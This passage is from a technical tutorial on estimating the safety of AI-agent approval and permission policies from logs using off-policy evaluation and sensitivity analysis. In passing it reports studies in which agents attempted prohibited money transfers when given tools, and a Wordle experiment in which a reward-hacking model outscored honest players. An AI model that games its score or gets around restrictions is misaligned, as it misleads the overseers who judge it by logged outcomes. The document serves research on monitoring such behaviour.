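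Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands and a reviewer blocks 200. Of the 800 that run, 8 cause harm. The harm rate among commands that ran is 1%, which accurately describes the current system, but the log can't show what the agent's rate would be without the reviewer. That rate would be 1% if the blocked commands were no worse than the rest, since two of them would have caused harm, and 20.8% if all 200 would have caused harm. The logged outcomes are the same in both cases. A competent reviewer blocks the worse commands, so applying the 1% rate to the blocked ones will usually understate the danger.

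Logs that record proposed actions at least let us count attempted violations separately from completed ones. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) drew this distinction in an experiment reported in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, requests to move money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into smaller ones. Each request ran without tools, with tools in an environment that blocked prohibited transfers, and with tools in an environment that recorded violations but let them through.

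Without tools, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. With tools, on requests that required some arithmetic first, it attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases in the blocking environment. In the permissive environment, it completed a prohibited transfer in 41% of cases. Someone who counted only completed violations would have found half as many.

The direction of that result is more convincing than its size. The permissive environment was supposed to let violations through, and the experimenters had switched off random sampling, so the two figures should have been close. The paper attributes the gap to execution constraints or enforcement by the environment, but these do not fully explain it. It also gives the number of cases per condition as 50 in one place and 100 in another. The models tested are well behind current ones, so their rates should not be applied to agents in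 use now.

The experiment gives a good reason to report attempts and completed harms separately. If a company tightens its permissions and completed harms fall from 40 a month to 5, users are safer. Judging whether the agent has improved requires looking at attempts. If those have stayed level, the company is relying entirely on the permissions to hold. Retries can inflate the attempt count, however. An agent that retries a blocked command five times adds five attempts to the log, so the count can rise after a company tightens its rules even if the agent isn't trying to do anything worse than before. Counting the sessions that contain at least one attempt removes most of that inflation.

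## How is an untried policy evaluated from an old log?

Suppose the company in the approval example wants to know how much harm would occur if software approved every action. It could switch everyone to automatic approval and measure the harm, but doing so could harm its users. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the result of one policy, called the target policy, from a log made under another, the logging policy.

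The standard methods assume that no confounder is missing from the log. Even when none is missing, the estimate can be badly wrong if the target policy would often take actions that the logging policy rarely took. This happens easily with language agents.

### Reweighting the sessions in the log

In the example, users chose manual approval for 80% of production sessions and 20% of sandbox sessions. To find the harm rate with everyone on manual, each manual sandbox session has to stand in for five sandbox sessions, because the other four ran on automatic. Inverse propensity weighting does this by dividing each outcome by the propensity of the choice that produced it:

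- Manual: (40/0.8 + 1/0.2) / 2,000 = 55 / 2,000 = 2.75%
- Automatic: (16/0.2 + 8/0.8) / 2,000 = 90 / 2,000 = 4.5%

To see why this works, suppose p is the propensity of manual approval among sessions with the same recorded context x. The log shows Y(manual) for only a fraction p of these sessions. If nothing unrecorded affected both the choice and the outcome, that fraction is a fair sample of the group. The sum of its outcomes is therefore, on average, p times the group's total, so dividing by p estimates that total. Adding the estimated totals for all contexts and dividing by the number of sessions estimates the harm rate if every session had used manual approval.

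A target policy can also depend on the context or involve chance. The weight for session i is then

w_i = π(a_i | x_i) / μ(a_i | x_i)

where π is the probability that the target policy would take the logged action and μ is the propensity under the logging policy. The estimate is the sum of w_i × Y_i over all n sessions, divided by n.

The company can use this to evaluate a rule that nobody followed, such as manual approval for all production sessions and automatic approval for all sandbox sessions. The estimate is (40/0.8 + 8/0.8) / 2,000 = 3.0%, compared with 3.25% in the log. The new rule would use manual approval for half of all sessions, just as users do now, but only for production sessions, which are more dangerous.

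A common variant, self-normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

estimate = Σ w_i Y_i / Σ w_i

Suppose a coin flip picks the approval mode in 100 sessions, manual comes up 60 times, and every session ends in harm. Plain weighting gives manual approval a harm rate of (60/0.5) / 100 = 120%, which is impossible, while the self-normalised version gives 100%. Self-normalising adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. In the earlier approval example, the weights for each mode add up to 2,000, the number of sessions, so both versions give the same figures.

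### Predicting outcomes, and combining the two methods

The direct method needs no propensities. The analyst fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of action a in context x, then averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a | x_i) r̂(x_i, a)

This estimate is accurate if the model's predictions are right, on average, for the actions the target policy would choose. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that analysts usually fit the model without considering the target policy. The model may then predict well for actions that are common in the log but poorly for those the target policy would choose.

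The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's predictions and uses weighted data to correct their errors:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i [ r̂(x_i, π) + w_i × (Y_i − r̂(x_i, a_i)) ]

Here r̂(x_i, π) is the average prediction over the target policy's actions in context x_i. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

In the approval example, the estimate is wrong only if the outcome model and the propensities are both wrong. Suppose the propensities are correct, at 80% for production and 20% for sandbox, but the outcome model ignores the type of task and predicts 4.1% harm for every manual session. It expects 32.8 harmful sessions among the 800 manual production sessions, where there were 40, and 8.2 among the 200 manual sandbox sessions, where there was 1. The correction is (7.2/0.8 − 7.2/0.2) / 2,000, or −1.35 percentage points, which brings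 4.1% down to the correct 2.75%. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity to 50%. The prediction errors add up to zero within each type of task, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 2.75%.

| Estimated harm rate, everyone on manual | Correct propensities | All propensities set to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome model | 2.75% | 2.75% |
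| Outcome model that ignores task type | 2.75% | 4.1% |

Dudík and colleagues show that the doubly robust estimator's bias is the average of Δ × δ, where Δ is the error in the predicted outcome and δ = 1 − μ/μ̂ is the relative error in the estimated propensity μ̂, with μ the true propensity. If the predictions are off by 1 percentage point and the propensities by 10%, the bias is about 0.1 percentage points. The team tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets by revealing the result of only one randomly chosen answer per example. The direct method, using a simple linear model, had a much larger bias than the other two, and the doubly robust estimator varied less than inverse propensity weighting. However, the team had set up the random choice themselves, so they knew the propensities exactly.

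If the log had no field for task type, both mistakes in the table would occur together, and the doubly robust estimate would be no better than the raw 4.1%. The method corrects for confounding only if at least one of its two models is right, and both would be missing task type.

### Overlap and effective sample size

All the weighting methods require overlap, which means the logging policy μ must have had some chance of taking any action a that the target policy π might take in a given context x. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) states this condition as μ(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0.

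Suppose the company had required manual approval in production, so that the log contained no automatic production sessions. Inverse propensity weighting would then estimate the harm rate under automatic approval everywhere as (8/0.8) / 2,000 = 0.5%, as if automatic approval never caused harm in production. The self-normalised version would give 1.0%, which is the sandbox rate. Neither calculation would produce an error message. The direct method would also return a number, by extrapolating from sandbox sessions or manual ones.

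Very thin overlap also makes the estimate unreliable. If users had chosen automatic approval in 1% of production sessions, the log would contain ten such sessions, each with a weight of 100. Each harmful session among them would add 5 percentage points to the estimate. The true rate is 4.5%, but the estimate would be around 0.5% if none of the ten caused harm, 5.5% if one did and 10.5% if two did.

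The effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of sessions. The 1,000 manual sessions in the original example have weights of 1.25 and 5, which gives an effective sample size of 640. If the log had only ten automatic production sessions, its 810 automatic sessions would have an effective sample size of about 40.

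Analysts often cap large weights, which is called clipping. A cap of 50 would halve the influence of each of those ten sessions. The estimate would then vary less, but it would be biased towards what happens in sandboxes.

### Why long sessions are hard

An agent acts many times in a session, and each action changes what it sees next. To evaluate a different agent, one needs the probability of the whole session under each policy. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the standard result, in which the weight is a product over the steps t:

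w = Π_t π(a_t | h_t) / μ(a_t | h_t)

Here h_t is the history up to that step. Files and websites respond to an action in the same way whichever policy took it, so their behaviour cancels out and the analyst doesn't need to model it. The analyst does still have to multiply many ratios.

Suppose the logging policy picks between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the target policy picks one of them 75% of the time. The ratio of the target policy's probability to the logging policy's is then 1.5 for the favoured action and 0.5 for the other, and a session's weight is the product of these ratios over all its steps. Over 20 steps, a session that always took the favoured action gets a weight of about 3,300, while a session split evenly between the two actions gets about 0.06. One session of the first kind therefore counts as much as about 59,000 of the second.

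In this example, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of about 1.25 with every step. A log of 10,000 sessions with 20 steps each has an effective sample size of about 115. At 50 steps, it would take about 70,000 sessions to reach an effective sample size of one, and the coding sessions in SWE-chat were longer still, averaging about 110 tool calls. An effective sample size calculated from the log can also be too high, because the log may not yet include the few sessions with enormous weights.

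Liu and colleagues tested five classical estimators on four agent benchmarks covering question answering, simulated science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. The target agents were further-trained models with varying amounts of random action mixed in, so they ranged from good to bad. The session weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Plain weighting ranked the agents roughly backwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 with their real performance (1 would be a perfect ranking). The doubly robust estimator's average was −0.15. Self-normalised weighting reached 0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute its successes to ties caused by numerical rounding, and in longer tasks a single session had nearly all the weight. Most of these correlations rest on only five agents each, so their exact values mean little, but the range of the weights is enough reason to distrust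 the estimates. The paper's own method, which simulates the environment, did better.

One partial remedy is to weight each outcome only by the steps before it. A harm at step 3 then involves three ratios, however long the session lasts. The problem almost disappears if the target policy differs from the logging policy at just one point. For example, if a company changes only who gets manual approval at the start of a session, the agent's own probabilities cancel and a single ratio remains. Old logs are therefore much better suited to evaluating a new rule for approval or routing than to evaluating a new model, which can act differently at every step.

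### Free text, fixed habits and missing harms

Textbook off-policy evaluation involves a short list of possible actions, such as which of ten adverts to show. A language agent writes text, and the possible responses to even a single prompt can vary too much for weighting to work. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used one model's answers to 4,961 chat prompts to evaluate four other configurations. For the three that really differed from the logged model, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

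A high effective sample size means that a few responses don't dominate the estimate, but the log may still lack the kind of response that the target policy would write. Landesberg and Narayan measured this coverage separately and found that only 19–49% of the logged responses fell in the range typical of the three target policies. Generating new responses and having a calibrated AI judge score them worked far better. It put 94% of pairs in the same order as a stronger AI judge, which served as the standard of correctness. Using this method for an agent also requires an environment in which it can produce new sessions.

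Wording inflates these differences, because two shell commands that delete the same folder count as different actions if their text differs by even one character. Analysts can instead group actions by what they do and add up the probabilities within each group. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea for responses that people have ranked. It weights by the probability of producing a set of responses in any order, which is higher than the probability of one particular order and so gives steadier ratios. For agents, grouping is valid only if every action in a group has the same effect on the outcome. A group called "delete a file" would not meet this condition, because it would combine scrap files with customer records.

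Many tool choices have the opposite problem, since they hardly vary. *AutoTool* (2025) examined 6,014 tool calls from 322 runs in a simulated science environment and found that the agent chose tools in predictable patterns. If an agent runs the tests after 99.9% of its edits, the log has very few examples of what happens when it doesn't, and each exception would get a weight of up to 1,000.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so overlap should vanish. In practice some randomness can remain, with unknown propensities. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding sessions partway through with the same model at temperature zero. One small model departed from its earlier actions in at least 90% of restarts, while another, served with different software settings, did so in about half. When a different model took over early in a session, its first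 command differed from the logged one in about three-quarters of cases. Gonuguntla compared the exact text of commands, so some of these differences may be only in wording.

Propensities are also often missing from the log. Dudík and colleagues use the term "perfect logging" for records that include the probability of each action when it was taken. Without these probabilities, an evaluator has to recompute them by feeding the logged text back through the model, which Landesberg and Narayan found unreliable. For an exact copy of the logged model, every ratio should be 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but they measured an effective sample size of 26%. They also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this kind of scoring of existing text for their chat models.

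The alternative is to fit a model that predicts the logging policy's choices from the recorded context. That context should contain only information available when the choice was made. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), which evaluates ways of choosing exercises for students, uses an ability score estimated from each student's complete record. A live tutoring system would not have that score for a new student. In an agent's log, a summary of the whole session could easily include signs of the harm the analyst is trying to predict.

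Finally, the log may contain no harm to reweight. If the 1,000 manual sessions had contained none, the estimate would be zero whatever the weights. The rule of three would then have to use the effective sample size of 640, which raises the upper limit on the harm rate from 0.3% to nearly 0.5%. Reweighting also can't reveal a harm that only the new model can cause.

### A health coach with seven users

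*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied these methods to a deployed agent. Seven students used a health coach that could run code, search the web and send email, and rated 280 of its 350 turns from one to five stars. To avoid the problem of free text, the researchers reduced each turn to two choices: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail.

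The system had not recorded propensities, so they were estimated with a fitted model for each choice, and the resulting ratios were multiplied, with a cap of 50. The models' calibration errors (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) were 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. The error for tools is large enough to matter. If the model gives a choice a 20% chance and the real figure is 4%, a turn that should have a weight of 25 gets a weight of 5. Few weights reached the cap, so extreme weights were rare, but this does not show that the propensities were right.

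They used self-normalised weighting to estimate an objective score, based mostly on whether tools worked, and a doubly robust estimator for user satisfaction. A combined score weighted the two according to the user's health literacy. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool was estimated to lower the objective score by 0.315 and satisfaction by 1.436 standard deviations.

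The gain in the average is uncertain. The 95% interval for always using a tool runs from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlaps the interval for never using one, −0.045 to 0.198. Always using a tool also did slightly worse on both parts of the combined score when they were reported separately (0.229 against 0.328 for the objective score, and −0.654 against −0.623 for satisfaction). Its lead therefore depends on how the combined score weights different users and parts. The subgroup result is even weaker evidence about which users tools would harm, because seven people were divided among four subgroups, an average of fewer than two in each. It is still a good reason to check subgroups before adopting a policy.

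Ozolcer and Bae describe their sample as small and narrow, and they acknowledge that reconstructed propensities can bias the results. They treat each turn as a separate decision and do not claim to estimate a policy's effect over a whole conversation. They still consider the method stable enough to guide changes before new user trials, which seems optimistic given the error in the tool propensities.

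### A good estimate of the wrong outcome

Off-policy evaluation estimates whatever outcome the log records. If that outcome measures safety poorly, more accurate propensities won't fix that. A post from August 2026, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, shows this in a setting where the propensities were known exactly.

In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The experimenter trained a small language model to play with a list of 156 words, made 15% of its guesses random so that every word had some chance of being guessed, and logged 2,000 games. The recorded score gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. Good players still tended to score well, but a player could also score well by collecting yellow tiles without solving the puzzle. Raising a score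 without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

The experimenter then used the log to estimate other players' scores and ran each player to check the estimate. True performance in the table depends on whether the player solves the puzzle and how quickly.

| Player | Effective sample size | Estimated score | Actual score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the logged player | 64% | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 | 0.255 |
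| Worse player | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.172 |
| Better player | 3% | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.527 |
| Reward hacker | 0% | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.047 |

The reward hacker has the highest score and by far the worst true performance, so even a perfect estimate of the score would have ranked it first. The experimenter treated estimates with an effective sample size below 5% as unreliable. The hacker's estimate matched its actual score exactly, but this was luck, since the estimate for a milder hacker was 0.321 when its actual score was 0.443.

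The weights also could not be used to tell which player was hacking. A low effective sample size meant only that a player had moved far from the logged one, and the better player had done so too. The experimenter compared another hacker with a harmless player at a similar distance from the logged player. None of six diagnostics passed a preset test of whether they tracked hacking more closely than distance. The share of guesses that the logged player would almost never make looked more promising, at 5% or less for harmless players and 15–16% for hackers. However, all the hackers had learned from scripted teachers that exploited the same flaw, after seven attempts to produce hacking through ordinary training had failed.

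The post describes a single run with one tiny model, so it is weak evidence about how to detect hacking in real agents. The design is sound for the narrower point about outcomes, because the propensities were exact and every player was also tested directly. Agent logs often record the same kind of outcome, such as whether a command ran without error or a user accepted an edit. An agent that gets around a restriction may complete more tasks, and a company that ranked policies by completed tasks would then prefer that agent's policy.

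## How wrong can the answer be when a cause is missing from the log?

Suppose the log in the approval example does not record task type (production or sandbox). The estimated propensity of manual approval is then 50% for all 2,000 sessions, and inverse propensity weighting gives (41/0.5) / 2,000 = 4.1% for manual approval and (24/0.5) / 2,000 = 2.4% for automatic. The direct method and the doubly robust estimator give the same two figures. The correct figures are 2.75% for manual and 4.5% for automatic, so all three methods wrongly rank automatic approval as safer.

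Collecting more data makes the company more confident in the wrong answer. The true difference is 1.75 percentage points in favour of manual approval. With 2,000 sessions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 3.3 points in favour of automatic approval. With 200,000 sessions in the same proportions, it narrows to between 1.5 and 1.9 points, still in favour of automatic approval.

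In *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) describe a real reversal of this kind in medicine. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that the data strongly supported a protective effect of beta carotene, a vitamin supplement, against lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among the men who took it. The most likely explanation is that people who take supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

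### Why tests on the log cannot find the problem

A second company could assign approval modes by coin flip and have true harm rates of 4.1% for manual approval and 2.4% for automatic. Its log contains 41 harmful and 959 harmless manual sessions, and 24 harmful and 976 harmless automatic ones. Without task type, the first company's log contains the same records. Any test computed from those records must give both companies the same result, yet only the second should switch to automatic approval. Taufiq (2025) proves in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that, without further assumptions, even an infinitely large log does not determine what an action would do unless everyone already takes it.

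The usual checks on propensities also pass when the propensities come from a log that lacks the confounder. In *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, Jeunen and London (2023) prove this of two checks for the logs of recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. One check compares how often each action appears in the log with its stated propensity, and the other confirms that the weights average 1. In the approval example, each of the 1,000 manual sessions gets a weight of 2 and the other 1,000 sessions get zero, so the average is 1. The effective sample size even improves, from 640 to 1,000, because deleting task type makes the manual weights equal.

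They also give a formula for the bias. Each outcome contributes its value, times the target policy's probability of the action, times the difference between 1/(estimated propensity) and 1/(true propensity). For manual approval, the 40 harmful production sessions get a weight of 2 when they should get 1.25, and the one harmful sandbox session gets 2 when it should get 5. The bias is therefore (40 × 0.75 − 1 × 3) / 2,000 = 1.35 percentage points, which is the gap between 4.1% and 2.75%. An analyst can't calculate this from the log because the formula requires the true propensities.

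Jeunen and London then simulated 2 million recommendations. One item pleased 70% of all users, while the other pleased everyone in a niche group and nobody outside it. The logging policy usually identified niche users correctly, but the log didn't record who they were. If half the users are in the niche and the logging policy errs 10% of the time, the niche item succeeds in 90% of its logged showings and looks better than the general one. It would succeed only 50% of the time if it were shown to everybody. In the simulation, the estimate was higher for the better item only when the logging policy erred so often that its choices were close to random.

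### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can work out the full range of answers consistent with the log instead of a single figure. In 1990, the economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind that need no assumption about why people chose as they did.

In the log, 1,000 sessions ran under manual approval, 41 of them harmful, and another 1,000 ran under automatic approval. If all 2,000 had run under manual approval, the harm rate would have been between 41 / 2,000 = 2.05%, if none of the automatic sessions would have caused harm under manual approval, and 1,041 / 2,000 = 52.05%, if all of them would have. By the same reasoning, the harm rate with every session under automatic approval would have been between 1.2% and 51.2%. The difference, manual minus automatic, could therefore be anything from −49.15 to +50.85 percentage points.

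With two options and a yes-or-no outcome, the worst-case bounds on the difference are always 100 percentage points apart, however large the log. They always include zero, because any log is consistent with the choice having made no difference in any session. They therefore can't show that one approval mode is safer than the other.

The bounds can still refute a claim about one mode. If a consultant promised that manual approval everywhere would bring harm below 2%, the log alone would disprove the promise, whatever had influenced users' choices. Taufiq uses bounds this way to test simulators. A prediction outside the bounds must be wrong, but one inside them may still be wrong. He applied the test to a simulator of human physiology, using records of 11,677 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis.

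The bounds on a single policy are also tighter when people already follow it most of the time. If 98% of sessions run on automatic, the bounds on the harm rate with every session on automatic are 2 percentage points apart, which is still wide for a harm that occurs in 1% of sessions.

Assuming only the direction of the confounding can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the company is sure that the sessions for which users pick manual approval are, on average, at least as risky as the rest. The automatic sessions would then have had a harm rate of at most 4.1% under manual approval, so the overall rate if every session used manual approval would be between 2.05% and 4.1%. Likewise, the overall rate if every session were automatic would be at least 2.4%. Manual approval could still be the worse option, but by no more than the 1.7 points in the raw comparison.

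Some questions can only be answered with bounds, even after a perfect experiment. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the share of individuals whom a treatment makes worse off, which a randomised trial can't determine because nobody receives both treatments. Even if the company knew the true rates of 2.75% and 4.5%, the share of sessions in which manual approval caused a harm that automatic approval would have avoided could be anywhere from 0% to 2.75%.

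### Limiting the strength of the missing cause

Narrower bounds require an assumption about how strongly the missing cause influenced people's choices. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhao and colleagues adopted from earlier work by Zhiqiang Tan, expresses this in odds, the probability of a choice divided by the probability of the alternative. Write e(x) for the propensity given the recorded context x, and e(x, u) for the propensity given the unrecorded cause u as well. The model assumes that

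1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

Learning the unrecorded cause can multiply or divide the odds of the choice by at most Λ. At Λ = 1, the unrecorded cause does not influence the choice.

In the example without task type, the propensity of manual approval is 50% (odds of 1). The true propensities are 80% in production (odds of 4) and 20% in the sandbox (odds of 1/4), so the right value of Λ is 4. An analyst who assumed Λ = 4 would know that each session's true propensity lay between 20% and 80%, and its weight between 1.25 and 5, but would not know which sessions had which weights.

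Zhao and colleagues find the most extreme self-normalised estimates that these weights allow. For the upper bound on manual approval, every harmful session gets the largest weight and every harmless one the smallest:

(41 × 5) / (41 × 5 + 959 × 1.25) = 14.6%

Swapping the weights gives a lower bound of 1.1%. The bounds for automatic approval are 0.6% and 9.0%. To allow for sampling error, the calculation is repeated on many random resamples of the data, and the outer percentiles of the results are used.

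A lower bound of 1.1% is too low, because 41 of the 2,000 sessions in the log (2.05%) caused harm under manual approval. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) shows that these bounds are nearly always too wide because they allow weights that are inconsistent with the data. The weights behind the 14.6% figure add up to about 1,404, but the manual sessions have to represent all 2,000. Requiring the weights to add up to 2,000 gives the narrowest bounds that the assumption supports, which statisticians call sharp.

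| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming no missing cause | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Λ = 4, sharp bounds | 2.56–10.25% | 1.5–6.0% |
| Λ = 4, bounds of Zhao and colleagues | 1.1–14.6% | 0.6–9.0% |
| Worst-case bounds | 2.05–52.05% | 1.2–51.2% |
| True rate | 2.75% | 4.5% |

At Λ = 4, the intervals for the two modes overlap, so the log cannot show which is safer. With the sharp bounds, the intervals begin to overlap at Λ = 41/24, or about 1.7. The missing cause would only have to move the chance of manual approval from 50% to 63% to reach that value. With the wider bounds, the overlap begins at about 1.3. Dorn and Guo warn that a finding can look fragile merely because the bounds are too loose.

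The assumption has to hold for every session, so it can fail when logs reflect fixed rules. If company policy requires manual approval for any change to a customer database, and the log doesn't show which sessions involved such a change, the true propensity for manual approval in those sessions is 100% and no finite Λ is large enough. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) extends the model to data in which overlap fails too. *Sensitivity Analysis of Inverse Probability Weighting Estimators of Causal Effects* (2023) extends it to more than two actions, as when a router chooses among several models.

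### The E-value

The marginal sensitivity model limits only the link between the missing cause and the choice. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced, also takes account of the link between the missing cause and the outcome. It is the smallest strength that both links would need, as risk ratios, for the missing cause to account for the whole of an observed association. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

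E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst inverts it first.

The formula comes from a limit on how much a missing cause can distort a risk ratio. If the cause is *a* times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of harm by *b*, it can inflate the observed ratio by at most a factor of *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). The E-value is the value of *a* when *a* equals *b* and this factor equals the observed ratio, RR.

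In the example, RR is 4.1/2.4 = 1.71 and the E-value is 2.8. Both of task type's links are stronger than that. Production work is four times as common among manual sessions as among automatic ones, and it is eight to ten times as likely as sandbox work to end in harm. If one link is weaker than 2.8, the other has to be stronger to explain the whole RR. A cause that was only twice as common among manual sessions would have to multiply the risk of harm by about 5.9.

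This kind of calculation began in an argument about smoking. In 1958, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed implausible. The reply was persuasive because people had some idea of how strong genetic effects are. In agent logs, strong confounders are common, and an E-value that would reassure an epidemiologist may be small compared with the effect of whether the agent is working on a live database or a test copy.

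A high E-value is also not evidence that a comparison is correct. In the example, the corrected comparison (4.5% against 2.75%) has an E-value of 2.7, which is slightly lower than the misleading comparison's E-value.

The figure above ignores sampling error, so *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* puts more weight on the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. With 2,000 sessions, that end is a risk ratio of 1.04, which has an E-value of only 1.2. With 200,000 sessions in the same proportions, that E-value would rise to 2.6, but the conclusion would be just as wrong.

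### Choosing a plausible value

The analyst still has to decide how strong the missing cause could be. A common approach is to drop a recorded field, see how much the propensities change, and use that change as a point of comparison for the missing cause.

Suppose the company's log records task type but may be missing another cause. Dropping task type changes the odds of manual approval by a factor of 4. The corrected finding, that manual approval is safer, becomes uncertain at Λ = 1.65. For production tasks, this corresponds to a missing cause that moves the chance of manual approval from 80% to 87%. A missing cause could therefore be much weaker than task type and still put the finding in doubt.

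A further cause could overturn the finding only if it were strong enough and worked in the right direction. Within each type of task, users would have to choose manual approval mostly for the safer jobs, but they seem more likely to choose it for the riskier ones.

The people who made the choices can also help set the assumed strength. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, recommend using expert knowledge, for example by consulting the doctors who chose the treatments. A company could ask a sample of users why they switched modes. Taufiq objects to this whole approach because nobody can verify the assumed strength from the log, so the resulting bounds may mislead. Comparison with recorded causes may also understate the strength, because logs mostly record what software captures easily, and a user's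 private knowledge that a server is live may have much more influence than any recorded field.

### Many steps

Small biases compound when the same missing cause influences many decisions in a session. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example that is easy to adapt to agents. Suppose half of all jobs are dangerous, every dangerous job ends in harm, and no safe job does. At each step, a user decides whether to check the agent's action. Checking has no effect on harm, but users check 55% of the time in dangerous jobs and 45% of the time in safe ones.

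The difference is hard to notice at any single step, but after 20 steps, a session in which the user checked every action is about 55 times as likely to be a dangerous job as a safe one. An evaluation of the policy "always check" would therefore estimate a harm rate of 98%, when the true rate is 50% whatever users do. More data would not correct this error. The ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Namkoong and colleagues conclude that estimates are almost always open to doubt when a missing cause can affect every decision.

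The parameter Γ compares the odds under two values of the missing cause, while the marginal sensitivity model compares the odds with and without taking that cause into account. The 55% and 45% in this example correspond to a Γ of about 1.5. In the approval example, Γ would be 16, because the odds of manual approval are 4 in production and 1/4 in the sandbox. Values from different studies can be compared directly only if the studies use the same parameter.

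Worst-case bounds also widen as sessions get longer. Taufiq shows that their width, as a share of the outcome's full range, is one minus the probability that the logged actions match the sequence of interest. If reviewers independently approve each action 90% of the time, they approve every action in 12% of 20-action sessions, so the bounds on the harm rate under "approve everything" are 88 percentage points wide. Taufiq's bounds can be tighter for sessions with particular recorded features. If reviewers approve 99.5% of actions in 20-action sessions that start in a documentation folder, the bounds for those sessions are about 10 points wide.

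The bounds are narrower when only one decision in the session is confounded. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis patients whose doctors used unrecorded information in the first decision about antibiotics, then followed standard rules based on recorded measurements. They generated the data with a Γ of 5. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better than withholding them for values of Γ up to 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler method. They found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps because there was too little overlap.

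Some agent sessions have this structure, because only the user's initial choice of permission mode depends on something the log omits. But if a person reviews every action, each approval can depend on unrecorded knowledge, and the session is closer to the example with 20 checks.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the analyst already knows the true effect is zero. If the analysis finds an effect anyway, something other than the safeguard must be causing it. The analyst knows the true effect from outside the log, so this is consistent with the earlier point about tests on the log.

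For approval modes, one candidate is whether the same system had an outage in the week before the session. The choice of approval mode can't have caused an earlier outage. Suppose such outages preceded 10% of production sessions and 2% of sandbox sessions. They would then have preceded 8.4% of manual sessions and 3.6% of automatic ones. An analyst who had no data on task type would see this difference and know not to trust the comparison of harm rates. Adjusting for task type would bring both figures to 6%.

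The check can detect a missing cause only if that cause affects both the control and the harm being studied. Using past outages as the control could show that manual sessions involve more fragile systems, but probably not that their users are more careless. Passing the check therefore rules out only causes that would have affected the control, though failing it is a strong warning.

Analysts can also replace the safeguard in the analysis and keep the outcome. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* studied whether shingles vaccination lowers the risk of dementia, and reran the analysis with flu vaccination instead to look for leftover confounding. With an agent's log, an analyst could replace the approval mode with a setting that can't affect safety, such as the colour theme. If sessions with a dark theme still had less harm after adjustment, the adjustment would have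 missed some difference between users.

### Proxies for the missing cause

Sometimes the log lacks the cause but contains a proxy, a field related to it. For example, a directory name might indicate whether a session ran in production. Adjusting for a proxy as if it were the cause removes only some of the confounding.

Suppose the directory name indicates the right task type in 80% of sessions. Adjusting for the directory name changes the estimate for manual approval from 4.1% to 3.7% and the estimate for automatic approval from 2.4% to 3.0%. These estimates are closer to the truth, but automatic approval still looks safer.

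If the analyst knows that the name is right 80% of the time, simple algebra can recover the missing table. Let P and S be the numbers of production and sandbox sessions among the 1,000 manual ones. The log shows 680 manual sessions with production-like names and 320 with sandbox-like names:

0.8P + 0.2S = 680

0.2P + 0.8S = 320

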